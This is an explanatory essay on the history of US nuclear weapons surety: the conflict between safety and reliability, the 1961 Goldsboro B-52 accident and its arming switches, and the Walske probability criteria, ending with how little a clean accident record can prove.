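# Nuclear weapons surety: how weapon designers built assurance without an accidental nuclear explosion to learn from, and what carries over to AI

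## What is nuclear weapons surety, and why could it not wait for accidents?

Nuclear weapons surety is the work of keeping nuclear weapons safe from accidents, secure against theft and sabotage, and under the control of the people entitled to order their use. The American term came into use some forty years after the first atomic bombs, when engineers and officers had already worked on each of these tasks for decades. The US Department of Energy, successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, designs and builds the weapons, and the Department of Defense holds them for most of their lives. Two of the Department of Energy's laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, design the nuclear parts. A third, Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque, supplies the arming, firing and safety systems around them.

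Official definitions of surety differ slightly. The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* equates it with weapons being safe, secure and under positive control. In *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, the Sandia engineer Alton Donnell (2011) lists the same three elements but notes that the Defense Department also includes reliability. A Sandia fact sheet, *The Safety and Security of Nuclear Weapons*, replaces control with reliability. The narrower definition, without reliability, is more useful because safety and reliability conflict.

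### Always and never

Engineers call the governing requirement always/never. A weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. According to Sandia National Laboratories' publicity for its documentary *Always/Never*, "never" has to cover accident, equipment failure, human mistake and malicious intent.

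The two halves of surety conflict in the design of individual parts. For example, a switch may leave a gap in the firing circuit until the crew closes it. In a crash, the gap keeps current away from the detonators. In war, the switch has to close, and if it sticks, the weapon is a dud.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each switch in a weapon has one chance in 1,000 of sticking open when the crew wants it closed, and one chance in 100 of closing by itself in a crash. With three switches in a row, any of which can stick, the chance of a dud is about 3 in 1,000, and the chance that a crash closes all three is one in a million. Each extra switch adds only about 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a dud and makes it 100 times less likely that a crash closes them all. But the hundredfold gain holds only if the switches fail independently, and one crash or fire can defeat several at once. The added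 chance of a dud also affects every weapon when the military needs to use it, while the benefit appears only in an accident that no commander expects to have.

When Sandia's engineers proposed switches for missile warheads that would close only on sensing the conditions of a real flight, the Army objected that another switch would make the weapons less reliable, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver. Sandia staff called these devices "goofproofers", meaning that they protected against errors by weapon handlers, and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. William Stevens, a former Sandia safety manager, describes the exchange in a history that the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute at George Washington University, obtained and published. General Thomas Power, who commanded the US bomber force,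 wrote in a letter of February 1959 that he wanted a balance between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other.

The Department of Defense's distinction between reliability and safety explains why more ordinary testing does not resolve the conflict. A weapon must work reliably only in normal environments, the conditions planners expect in storage, transport and wartime use. Safety concerns how a weapon fails, and it must hold both in those conditions and in abnormal environments such as an aircraft crash, a lightning strike or a shipboard fire, whether or not anyone is there to intervene. A weapon that has passed every reliability test may still fail dangerously in a fire.

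### From firing signal to nuclear yield

Ordinary explosives are sensitive because of their chemistry, but a nuclear device explodes only if its designers have arranged for it to, as Reese explains in *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a report for a military medical course. In the method called implosion, a layer of chemical explosive surrounds the nuclear material. A firing signal sets off detonators on the layer's surface simultaneously, and the explosive drives a shock wave inward. The shock wave compresses the material evenly from all sides until it becomes supercritical, meaning it can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The energy that the reaction releases is the nuclear yield.

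An implosion weapon works as designed only if its detonators fire together. If a fire or an impact sets off the chemical explosive at a single point, the shock wave travels across the weapon from one side and breaks it apart without compressing it evenly. The yield from a one-sided explosion depends on the design, though, so Reese is a little too reassuring in treating this as a safety feature built into implosion. In the late 1950s, American laboratories were only beginning to insist that every weapon be safe in such an explosion. Stray current is a separate danger, because if it reaches the detonators in the way the firing signal would, the weapon detonates as designed.

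The worst outcome of an accident is a nuclear detonation. For safety purposes, the Department of Defense defines this as a release of nuclear energy greater than that from four pounds of TNT. The threshold is tiny compared with weapon yields of millions of tons, so even a weak nuclear reaction counts as a failure.

The chemical explosive has gone off alone far more often. In May 1957 a bomb fell out of a B-36 bomber approaching Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico and took the bomb bay doors with it. Its chemical explosive detonated on the ground, dug a crater about 25 feet across and 12 feet deep, and threw debris as far as a mile. The nuclear material was on the aircraft but not in the bomb, and surveyors found no radioactivity beyond the lip of the crater. This account comes from the Defense Department's accident summaries, which the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research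 group, reprinted with comments in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981).

The third possibility is plutonium dispersal, which also needs no nuclear reaction. A fire or the weapon's chemical explosive scatters plutonium as fine particles. Plutonium's radiation cannot get through the outer layer of skin, so standing near it for a few days carries little risk, but a speck of dust lodged in the body is a long-term danger. Reese expected clean-up to take months and monitoring to last years. An expert panel whose findings are summarised in *Nuclear weapon safety* ranked dispersal well below a sizable nuclear yield but still called it a potentially serious hazard, especially when a chemical detonation turns the plutonium into an aerosol.

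### The sealed pit

For the first decade or so, the United States could meet the "never" half with almost no analysis. Crews kept the nuclear material in a capsule, apart from the bomb, and inserted it shortly before use, sometimes in the bomb bay on the way to the target. Plummer and Greenwood, in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety, because the weapon did not physically exist until someone assembled it. An officer could see that the capsule was not in the bomb, without having to estimate how a switch would behave in a fire.

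Accidents tested the arrangement. In October 1957 a B-47 bomber crashed just after take-off from Homestead Air Force Base in Florida. The bomb burned and smouldered for about four hours, and its chemical explosive partially detonated twice. The capsule was in its own case in the crew compartment, and the recovery team found it intact, with slight heat damage.

The need for military readiness ended this. As fear of a surprise Soviet attack grew, planners concluded that they would have no time to assemble weapons after a warning. A 1958 Joint Chiefs of Staff paper required part of the bomber force to stand on continual alert, fully armed. In the late 1950s, designers responded with the sealed-pit weapon, which leaves the factory with its nuclear material permanently inside. Readiness was the main reason for the change, but Donnell notes that a sealed design also protected the material from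 its surroundings and needed much less maintenance, and Weaver adds that it was safer for the people who handled it.

Once weapons were sealed, their safety depended on switches and other internal components instead of distance. These components had to keep energy away from the detonators whatever happened outside the weapon. Richard Brodie, a Sandia safety specialist who reviewed the whole programme in 1987, wrote that the old system had achieved safety in a "visible and almost absolute manner". The safety of a sealed weapon could not be seen in that way. In many weapons, the new design also put plutonium beside the chemical explosive, so a crash that would once have left only a crater could now contaminate the surrounding land with plutonium.

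Officials were slow to understand this. According to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), President Eisenhower and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs gave the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, an optimistic account of weapon safety in early 1958 without knowing that the new design was coming. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that their statements did not apply to sealed-pit weapons and warned that a crash might scatter plutonium widely enough to force evacuations. The Joint Chiefs answered that the weapon's four separate control mechanisms made the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation negligible. In August a briefing officer told Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". These assurances relied on the number of control mechanisms and included no evidence about what a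 crash would do to all four at once. That question became urgent when a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961.

### Thirty-two accidents

The official list has 32 American accidents between 1950 and 1980, and in none of them was there even a partial nuclear detonation. The definition behind the list is broad. An accident is an unexpected event involving nuclear weapons or their components that leads to any of the following:

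- an accidental or unauthorised launch, firing or use that could create a risk of war;
- a nuclear detonation;
- a non-nuclear detonation, or the burning of a weapon or a radioactive component;
- radioactive contamination;
- the seizure, theft or loss of a weapon or radioactive component, including dropping it deliberately from an aircraft in trouble;
- a public hazard, actual or implied.

The military code name for such an event is broken arrow. Less serious events have other names, and the line between the categories has moved. When officials compiled the final list in the winter of 1980–81, they removed a January 1966 case in which a warhead separated from a Navy missile aboard a ship in Florida, fell about eight feet and was dented, and classed it as a significant incident instead. In *How Many Broken Arrows?*, Maggelet and Oskins (2014) trace the total from 17 in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and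 then to 32. They point out that the list still omits four launch accidents with Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, although the Defense Department told the press about at least two of them at the time.

Even taken at face value, 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Each of the first ten accidents listed, from February 1950 to October 1957, involved either a bomb without its capsule inserted or capsules without a bomb. A nuclear explosion was physically impossible in all ten, so they provide no evidence about the safety of sealed-pit weapons. The record relevant to that newer design starts later and is shorter.

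### Learning before the accident

Aviation had become safer through a method engineers call fly-fix-fly. An airline or air force operates an aircraft, investigates its crashes, corrects the faults it finds, and flies again. The method works well when accidents are frequent enough to learn from, small enough for society to bear, and likely to leave evidence.

The US ballistic missile programme of the 1950s and 1960s strained all of these conditions. The Air Force was hurrying to develop missiles, silos and ground equipment at the same time, so a fault in how they fitted together could go unnoticed until the whole system was running. No pilot was on board to cope with a malfunction or describe it afterwards. The missiles held tons of volatile propellant, and explosions destroyed two Titan I silos in California, in 1960 and 1962, and four Atlas F silos in New Mexico and Oklahoma in 1963 and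 1964. With losses like these, fixing faults only after accidents was a poor way to build a deterrent.

The Air Force responded with system safety, which it began to require of its missile contractors in 1962 and which the Defense Department made a general military standard in 1969. System safety starts before anything operates. Engineers list the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to a loss, such as fuel vapour in a closed silo. They work backwards from each hazard to the combinations of component failures and human actions that could cause it. Then they change the design to remove those combinations, or add controls where they cannot, and check that the changes work. One of the best-known tools to come out of this programme is the fault tree, which Bell Laboratories devised in the early 1960s to study how a Minuteman missile might launch without a proper order. The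 tree starts from the unwanted event and branches downward into everything that would have to go wrong for it to happen.

Weapon designers had the stronger reason to work this way, since the programme could survive the disaster of a missile exploding in its silo but not an accidental nuclear explosion. Bombers on alert carried weapons of several megatons, hundreds of times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A classified Sandia study of February 1959, which the National Security Archive published in 2014, was apparently written by the young physicist Carl Carlson. Besides the physical destruction, Carlson feared that public and diplomatic outrage would lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness and nuclear capability". Worse, he wrote, "an accident might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". An explosion at an air base would look much like an attack in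 the minutes before anyone knew its cause. The official definition of an accident puts the risk of war first for the same reason.

Carlson's first fear also suggests that "always" and "never" are not simple opposites. A single accidental explosion could have led to weapons across the whole force being taken off alert, and the generals would then have lost far more readiness than from any extra switch.

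Surety engineers still learned from accidents by studying crashes and fires that produced no nuclear yield. Weaver concedes that most designers of the 1950s and 1960s believed their weapons were safe until accidents and tests showed otherwise. Feedback from accidents worked badly at first. Carlson had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services, and one of his two main recommendations was a channel for reporting every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission.

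He argued that absolute safety was impossible if weapons were to be kept ready for use, and that what remained was "playing percentages". Excluding human error, he put the chance of a spontaneous nuclear detonation at one in a hundred million. No accident record could support that figure, because it would take hundreds of millions of trials, and the United States had only a few dozen accidents, most of them unlike one another. After some thirty years at Sandia, Stevens concluded that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". Yet somebody had to decide whether the weapons on the bombers were safe enough to fly, and had to justify that confidence when an accidental nuclear explosion had never happened.

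## What happened to the two bombs at Goldsboro in 1961?

On the night of 23 January 1961, a B-52 bomber from Seymour Johnson Air Force Base, near Goldsboro, was on airborne alert over the Atlantic with two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs on board. Airborne alert kept armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them all on the ground. During refuelling, the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the B-52's right wing. The base told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off surplus fuel, but the leak worsened and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. He still had control, so the base called him in. At about 10,000 feet, while testing how the aircraft handled before landing, he lost control. A wing, or part of one, had apparently come off. Five of the eight crew survived.

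H. D. Bickelman, a Sandia engineer, arrived the following evening with colleagues from Los Alamos and the Atomic Energy Commission. He recorded in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (Bickelman, 1961) that both bombs were still on board when the survivors bailed out, and that every switch was at "safe". The rules for airborne alert required seals on the lock of each bomb rack and on two cockpit controls, and pins in the mechanism that started the bomb's electrical sequence. As far as anyone could establish, the crew had followed the rules and nobody had armed either bomb.

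### What a deliberate drop required

In wartime, a Mark 39 dropped by parachute would have gone through roughly these steps:

1. The crew pulls a lanyard running from the cockpit to the bomb bay, which draws the safing pins out of the bomb's arming rods.
2. From the cockpit, the crew sends a low-voltage signal that turns the arm/safe switch inside the bomb to "arm".
3. The bomb falls from its rack. The arming rods pull out and trigger a small generator, which starts a low-voltage battery and a timer.
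4. The parachute opens, and a pressure-sensitive switch closes once the bomb has fallen far enough.
5. The timer runs out and starts a high-voltage battery, the source of energy for the detonators.
6. The bomb hits the ground, and a crush switch in its nose sends the firing signal.

The crew had to act in the first two steps. The others followed from the fall.

### The first bomb

The bomb in the rear bay came down by parachute. Bickelman found its arming rods gone and the holes for the safing pins undamaged, so something had drawn the pins out almost straight. He concluded that the lanyard, which was fixed at one end in the pilots' compartment, had pulled them out when the aircraft tore apart, just as a crew member would have. Two other Sandia engineers, J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, examined the recovered parts in Albuquerque and reached the same conclusion in a February 1961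 report, according to the National Security Archive. The pins had to move sideways to come out, so a simple jolt or drop should not have removed them. But Brodie's 1987 safety review, which Wellerstein (2013) quotes in *The final switch*, attributes their removal to the bending and twisting of the bomb bay.

From then on, the bomb behaved as if a crew had dropped it. The generator worked, the low-voltage battery fired and the parachute opened. Every contact in the pressure switch closed, the timer ran to the end, and the high-voltage battery fired. According to Brodie, the crush switch delivered the firing signal on impact. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein transcribes, an engineer says, "When it hit the ground, it tried to fire." The disposal team found the bomb standing upright with its nose about 18 inches into sandy soil and its parachute hanging in the trees.

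The arm/safe switch was still at "safe", so the firing sequence could not get past it. Bickelman also found a second switch, on the high-voltage side, at "safe". But that switch would have moved only if the arm/safe switch had passed current to it, so it gave no separate protection.

Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, points out that the danger was that the bomb's own firing system would set it off as designed, with the full yield of about four megatons. Some commentators dismissed the story when it resurfaced in 2013 because an implosion bomb is very hard to set off by accident, but that difficulty is irrelevant if the firing system works as designed. The bomb would have exploded at ground level, where fallout is worst, and Wellerstein estimates that nearly a thousand square miles would have received fatal levels of it.

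### The second bomb

The bomb in the forward bay came loose later and at a lower altitude. From how long its timer had run, Bickelman estimated that its arming rods had come out at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, though he warned that the bomb's speed at that moment was a guess. The lock on its rack had held while the structure around it tore away. The lock's seal was still in place, and a large piece of the aircraft was still attached to the rack.

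This bomb's pins and rods had come out too. Its low-voltage battery fired, its timer started, and the mechanism for releasing the parachute operated, but the parachute did not open, for reasons Bickelman could not determine. After 12 to 15 seconds the bomb hit the ground at full speed, which stopped the timer. The high-voltage battery had not fired.

The bomb left a crater five feet deep and nine feet across, and the first people on the scene assumed that its chemical explosive had detonated. Cave-ins and water slowed the digging, and the recovery team did not definitely locate the bomb until 27 January. Bickelman could tell from the condition and position of the recovered parts that the explosive had not gone off. Brodie wrote in a review 26 years later that it had, and that only one of the two bombs lost its pin. Bickelman's account is the better evidence on both points, because he was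 there during the digging and examined the parts himself. Donnell also records no explosion.

| Step | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Out | Out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Stayed shut |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Stopped on impact |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Indicator at "arm", contacts never closed |

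The last entry for the second bomb has caused most of the confusion about it. When the team dug out its arm/safe switch, the indicator read "arm". The impact had turned the indicator and wrecked the inside of the switch, but all the signs were that the electrical contacts had never moved to the armed position. In June 2014, the National Security Archive published an earlier release of de Montmollin and Hoagland's report. The Archive's introduction said that the weapon could have detonated if the shock had not also damaged those contacts, and Boing Boing's *New truths revealed about 1961* (2014) reproduced that wording. Two days after publishing, the Archive revised its page to say that the second bomb was not close to detonation. The revision is right, because without the high-voltage battery the detonators had no energy to fire, whatever the position of the switch. Still, it was disturbing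 that the impact could move even the indicator, since the same kind of switch had just kept the first bomb from detonating.

The Air Force never recovered a part of the second bomb that contained uranium. It bought an easement over the land, so anyone who wants to dig there needs permission. Monitors detected no radiation in the area.

### Did the safeguards fail?

Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs "behaved in a normal manner" and that Sandia's components had performed as expected in bombs that were in a safe condition when they left the aircraft. He also praised the Air Force's handling of the public. Officials told reporters that the weapons were safe and posed no radiological hazard, and the local papers dropped the subject after a second day of human-interest stories.

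In 1969, Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, checked a popular account of the accident. He found several errors, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed that the country had come close to disaster. He wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and "a major catastrophe" (Vermont Public, *Document Sheds New Light on the Time the U.S. Almost Nuked*, 2013). By his count, three of the bomb's four "fail safe" devices had failed (Michael Krepon, *Ghosts in the Machine*, Arms Control Wonk, 2013), and he thought the fourth could easily have shorted (Live Science, *US Air Force Almost Detonated Atomic Bomb Over North Carolina*).

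The memo became public only after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it while researching *Command and Control*, his book on nuclear weapon accidents. The Guardian published it in September 2013 (Los Angeles Times, *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes*, 2013). Schlosser told reporters that the public had been assured such a thing was impossible and that this bomb "very nearly did" detonate (Deccan Herald, *US nearly detonated atomic bomb*).

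Bickelman and Jones agree that each step up to the firing signal took place in the first bomb, and that the arm/safe switch blocked the signal. Bickelman considers the pressure switch and the timer normal because they did exactly what their designers intended after a drop, while Jones considers them failures because they did nothing to stop the bomb. Counts also vary with which devices the writer includes. The historian Chuck Hansen, in ibiblio's *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*, likewise says that three of four arming safety devices operated, but he lists two switches that did not. The second is presumably the high-voltage switch, which depended on the first.

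Sources differ on which switch prevented a nuclear explosion. William Burr of the National Security Archive credits the T-249, the control box in the cockpit, while Bickelman credits the arm/safe switch inside the bomb. The two were connected, since the box sent the signal that moved the switch. But fire had destroyed most of the cockpit equipment, so Bickelman had to infer the box's position from the bombs' own switches, which had been at "safe."

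People disagree about whether the switch worked or the country was lucky, and the 1961 reports cannot settle it. The investigators established that no arming signal reached the switch in that break-up. Jones asked what might have happened in a slightly different one, if a torn live wire had touched the wire that led to "arm". Such a short circuit would have bypassed the cockpit controls, so the seals on them would have made no difference. Brodie raised the same problem in 1987. Any source of the right low voltage could turn the switch, and the wire to it might be tens of feet long, so Brodie asked how anyone could claim that a crash would never put current on it.

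Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was worried about an accidental explosion well before Jones wrote. In January 1963, while arguing against letting commanders use nuclear weapons without asking the president first, he told State Department officials that crashes in North Carolina and Texas had come within "the failure of two wires to cross" of a nuclear explosion. Wellerstein quotes this from the meeting notes. McNamara was repeating what others had told him, and he used one phrase for two quite different accidents, so his remark is better evidence of official alarm than of what happened in the wiring.

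Wellerstein accepts that the last switch worked as intended but finds that "cold comfort". One of the engineers in the Sandia film similarly says that some people can say the bomb worked exactly as designed and others that all but one switch operated. Both descriptions are accurate, but Jones's description is the better guide to how safe the bomb was before the crash, because nothing in the switch's design guaranteed that it would hold.

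### The record of the switch

Before Goldsboro, engineers had worried mainly about what crews might do with these controls. In his 1959 survey, Carlson called the T-249 the "almost universal aircraft monitor and control box". The Air Force was already planning to put it under lock and key. Other proposals were to arm the bombs by remote control and to add a "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm. According to the National Security Archive's account of Stevens's history, safety experts thought it "too easy to arm a bomb", and this led to the T-380 readiness switch, which a second crew member had to operate. The Goldsboro aircraft carried one. The switch was a sensible precaution against a confused or malicious airman, but not against a short circuit further down the wire.

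The switches were unreliable even without a crash. Donnell reports that 25 ready/safe switches, as the type is also known, operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 because of equipment malfunction or human error. In the Sandia film, an engineer speaks of "some 30-some incidents" and adds that the weapons at Goldsboro fortunately did not have the same fault. Neither source gives the number of switches in service, so the counts don't give a failure rate. Donnell also notes that the switches came in many variations, so the total may be a poor guide to the reliability of the Mark 39's.

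The incidents are alarming because the same fault could have been present when an aircraft broke up, as one did at Goldsboro. A switch that slips to "arm" on a parked aircraft does nothing by itself, since the bomb is still on its rack with its pins in. But if the first bomb at Goldsboro had had that fault, nothing would have remained to stop the detonation. Crews and equipment produced the fault at least 25 times over twenty years.

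### How the crash imitated a bombing run

Most of the Mark 39's arming steps tested whether the bomb had been dropped. The arming rods come out when it leaves the rack, the pressure switch closes when it has fallen far enough, and the timer gives it time to get clear of the aircraft. These steps protect well against many accidents on the ground, because a bomb that slips off a trolley or burns inside a parked bomber never falls thousands of feet.

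At Goldsboro, however, the bombs did fall from the aircraft. The rods and the pressure switch responded correctly to the drop, but they could not detect whether anyone had ordered it. Only the safing pins and the arm/safe switch depended on a human decision. Engineers had added the lanyard so that the crew could pull the pins without leaving the cockpit, and when the aircraft broke up, the motion of the wreckage pulled them out through the lanyard.

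So a safeguard against accidental use has to respond to something that only deliberate use produces. A fall from an aircraft doesn't qualify, and neither does a simple low-voltage current, which a damaged aircraft can supply in many places. Sandia designed the devices that later replaced these switches around this requirement.

### Four safeguards and one break-up

Censors have removed much of the description of the safety arrangements from the Joint Chiefs' 1958 paper, so it is uncertain whether its four control mechanisms are the same as the four devices Jones counted. Either way, having four devices gave little protection at Goldsboro, because a single event defeated most of them. The aircraft's break-up pulled the pins and threw the bomb clear of its rack, which pulled the rods. The pressure switch, the timer and the batteries then operated as they would in any fall through the air.

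Jones's "three of four" can therefore mislead in the opposite direction from the Joint Chiefs' "four", because it suggests three separate malfunctions. There was one malfunction, the pulling of the pins, and its consequences followed in order. The arm/safe switch was the only safeguard on the first bomb that the break-up did not defeat.

Two crew members had to act before either bomb could arm, so in principle a mistake by one of them was harmless. But both cockpit controls acted through a single wire to a single switch, so damage to that wire could bypass both at once.

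De Montmollin and Hoagland were more worried by the lanyards than by the switch. General Power had proposed removing the lanyards in his letter of February 1959, but because he thought other arrangements would suit his crews better. Alteration 197, which removed them, had been approved in January 1960, but neither Goldsboro bomb had received it a year later. The two engineers urged the Air Force to fit it quickly to all bombs of the family on airborne alert. The alteration also added a new arm/safe switch that kept the low-voltage battery from starting while set to "safe", so the safing pins were no longer necessary. On the first bomb, the alteration would have stopped the sequence near the beginning, but it would also have left even more depending on the arm/safe switch, the safeguard that Jones trusted least.

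By October 1961, a Sandia report that Delfred Olson drafted and Stevens finished treated equipment failures caused by a weapon's surroundings as a separate hazard from spontaneous malfunctions, which were "never assumed to be negligible". The bombers kept flying with their weapons on board. Krepon notes that the Pentagon ended airborne alert only after another B-52 crashed in Greenland in January 1968.

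## How safe was safe enough, and could anyone measure it?

In the 1950s the US military tried to work out how often the public would tolerate an accidental nuclear explosion. One Defense Department study used natural disasters as its benchmark, assuming that Americans would accept such accidents about as often as major earthquakes. According to Weaver, who takes the figures from Schlosser's *Command and Control*, the study recommended a maximum annual probability of 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for the less powerful atomic bombs.

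One chance in 125 a year comes to about one in five over thirty years. That may be a fair rate for a destructive earthquake, but natural disasters don't carry the two risks Carlson feared, a mistaken war and a forced retreat from readiness, such as taking an air force off alert. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (S2C is Sandia's shorthand for safety, security and control), wrote that comparing nuclear weapons with other human risks is counterproductive at best.

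A second study put the chance at one in 10 million for any one weapon over its whole life, provided that it stayed in storage. For weapons loaded onto aircraft, its figures for each decade were one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100% for an atomic bomb. Weaver does not explain how many weapons or flights those decade figures cover. But the risk was clearly much higher in flight than in storage, and the Air Force had wanted sealed-pit weapons so that it could keep them on aircraft. Across 10,000 weapons, even the storage figure amounts to a one in 1,000 chance that some weapon explodes in storage during its lifetime.

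Other studies examined the weapons themselves rather than what the public would accept. In February 1957, after Secretary of the Air Force Donald Quarles had raised concerns about sealed-pit designs, the military formed a board of officers under a Navy captain, William Klee, to examine the 14 sealed-pit projects then in development. The board produced 18 recommendations in less than seven weeks. Some people at Sandia complained of "nit-picking" and "incredible what-iffing", but the laboratory responded by calculating how likely the arming and firing systems were to fail.

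Fred Charles Iklé of the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, focused on human behaviour. His October 1958 study dealt with accidental and unauthorised detonation, though according to Stevens his main concern was deliberate misuse. The study contributed to the formal screening of people in critical jobs, and Iklé also suggested sealing a lock inside the warhead, an early version of the later coded locks. Neither remedy depends on a probability. Engineers could at least try to measure how often a switch failed, but no one had comparable data on officers who might decide to start a war.

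Four months later, Carlson wrote that safety came down to "playing percentages". His figure of one in a hundred million for a spontaneous detonation had the same gap, because it excluded human error. He was honest about the need to accept some risk, but playing percentages requires knowing them, and he had few data on past accidents and little understanding of exactly what had happened in them.

### One in a million of what?

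The National Security Archive's summary of Carlson's report does not specify whether his figure of one in a hundred million applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, or to one year or a lifetime. If it covered the whole stockpile for its lifetime, the risk was negligible. If it covered one weapon for one year, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons kept for ten years would have had about one chance in 1,000 of an accidental explosion, which is 100,000 times higher.

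By the 1960s the official requirements reflected this confusion. A typical one, which Stevens quotes in adapted form, limited the chance of a premature nuclear detonation from random component failure to one in a million "during storage, transportation, handling and maintenance". Stevens calls such limits dimensionless because they did not specify whether they applied to one weapon or a whole stockpile, or over what period. For accidents, some agencies calculated the chance of a nuclear yield assuming an accident had already happened, while others multiplied this by the chance of the accident, which gave a far smaller result. Weaver notes that nobody could be sure whether a given design met its requirement.

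Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Defense Department's link to the Atomic Energy Commission, took this up in 1967 out of both political and engineering concern. If the one-in-a-million probability applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the national risk was about one in 100, which no official could have defended in public. Sandia's engineers told Walske that they had been designing for one in a million per accident involving one weapon. The requirement as written did not reflect this, and a hostile reader could have used it to argue that the government accepted a one-in-100 chance of disaster.

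### The Walske letter

On 14 March 1968 Walske sent the Atomic Energy Commission new standard wording for bombs and warheads. The limits it set are now known as the Walske criteria.

| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a premature nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal environments, before launch or the pre-arm signal | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environments, before launch or the pre-arm signal | 1 in a million per exposure or accident |
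| Warheads after launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |

A weapon must receive the pre-arm signal before the later arming and firing steps can take place. For a missile warhead, this signal was the acceleration of launch (Wolfgang 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). Walske described the post-launch limit as a minimum standard that might need to be tightened for particular weapons.

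The limit for abnormal environments assumes that the accident has already happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bomber on alert has a one-in-10,000 chance of crashing in a given year, and that a crash has a one-in-100 chance of setting off its bomb. The chance of a nuclear explosion in that year is one in a million, so an agency that multiplied the two figures could report that it had met a limit of one in a million. But anyone near the wreck would face a one-in-100 chance of a nuclear explosion. Multiplying the figures hides how dangerous the bomb is in a crash, because the aircraft rarely crashes.

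Leaving out the chance of an accident also makes weapon designers responsible only for what they can control. They can make a bomb safer in a crash, but they don't decide how often the Air Force flies, refuels in mid-air or lands on ice. If a commander doubles the number of flights, the country's risk doubles, but the weapon's figure under Walske's wording stays the same.

The passages that Stevens and Wolfgang reproduce from the letter refer to a "premature nuclear detonation" and give no yield. Wolfgang's restatement uses the Defense Department's general threshold of four pounds of TNT, which a yield of five pounds exceeds just as five megatons does. But the threshold counts only nuclear energy, so all the chemical explosive could go off and scatter plutonium over a town without exceeding it.

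Two accidents shortly before Walske's letter spread plutonium without producing a nuclear yield, so both count as successes under his criteria. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain, and the chemical explosive in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground. In January 1968, less than two months before the letter, another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, and all four of its bombs were destroyed. Soon afterwards, Stevens asked a small task group what chance of plutonium dispersal the public might accept. The group concluded that the goal would have to be so strict that no weapon design could accommodate the constraints. Deliberate, unauthorised acts proved even harder to quantify, and Stevens ended the work. Walske's limits also leave out such acts, because they cover only component malfunctions.

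### Checking the arithmetic

According to the National Security Archive, Brodie described the new standard in his 1987 review as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more, in either kind of environment. At first sight this does not match Walske's letter, which has no annual limit and no limit for the arsenal. But the figures do agree, given two assumptions:

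- **Normal environments.** Ten thousand weapons at one in a billion each give one in 100,000 over the weapons' lifetime. If they serve for about ten years, that is one in a million a year.
- **Abnormal environments.** If there is about one accident a year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation, the annual risk is again one in a million.

Together they allow about two in a million a year. Stevens reports that Walske estimated the national risk at one in 100,000, which is the lifetime figure for normal environments before dividing by ten. Walske thought this risk was probably acceptable. If the ceilings in the study that used earthquakes as a yardstick also applied to the whole arsenal, the new standard was several times stricter than those ceilings for hydrogen bombs and thousands of times stricter for atomic bombs.

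The accident rate is the weaker half of the calculation. The official list has 32 accidents over 31 years, or about one a year. But one accident can involve several weapons, as at Palomares and Thule. If the limit applies to each weapon, as Sandia's engineers intended, a crash with four bombs carries four times the risk of a crash with one. The annual figure also depended on the Air Force's safety record in any given year.

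Walske wrote that, based on informal talks with the laboratories, he did not expect the standards to add to development time or cost. People at the laboratories evidently thought their designs already met the limits or could easily be made to, but nobody at the time had the evidence to tell whether the designs met them.

### How much can a clean record prove?

Suppose that every accident has the same chance, *p*, of causing a nuclear detonation, and that accidents are independent of one another. The chance that *n* accidents all end without a detonation is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record makes large values of *p* implausible, though it can never prove that *p* is zero. Statisticians often set an upper bound at the value of *p* that would give a clean record only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 puts this 95% upper bound at about 3/*n*.

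For 32 accidents, the bound is about 9%, so the official record of American nuclear weapon accidents is statistically compatible with a weapon that produces a nuclear explosion in one accident out of eleven. Leaving out the ten early accidents in which a nuclear explosion was physically impossible reduces the number to 22 and raises the bound to about 13%. Lowering the bound to Walske's one in a million would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion.

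Walske's limit for normal environments is even harder to verify from service records. If 10,000 weapons completed their service lives without incident, the upper bound would be three in 10,000 per lifetime, which is 300,000 times the limit.

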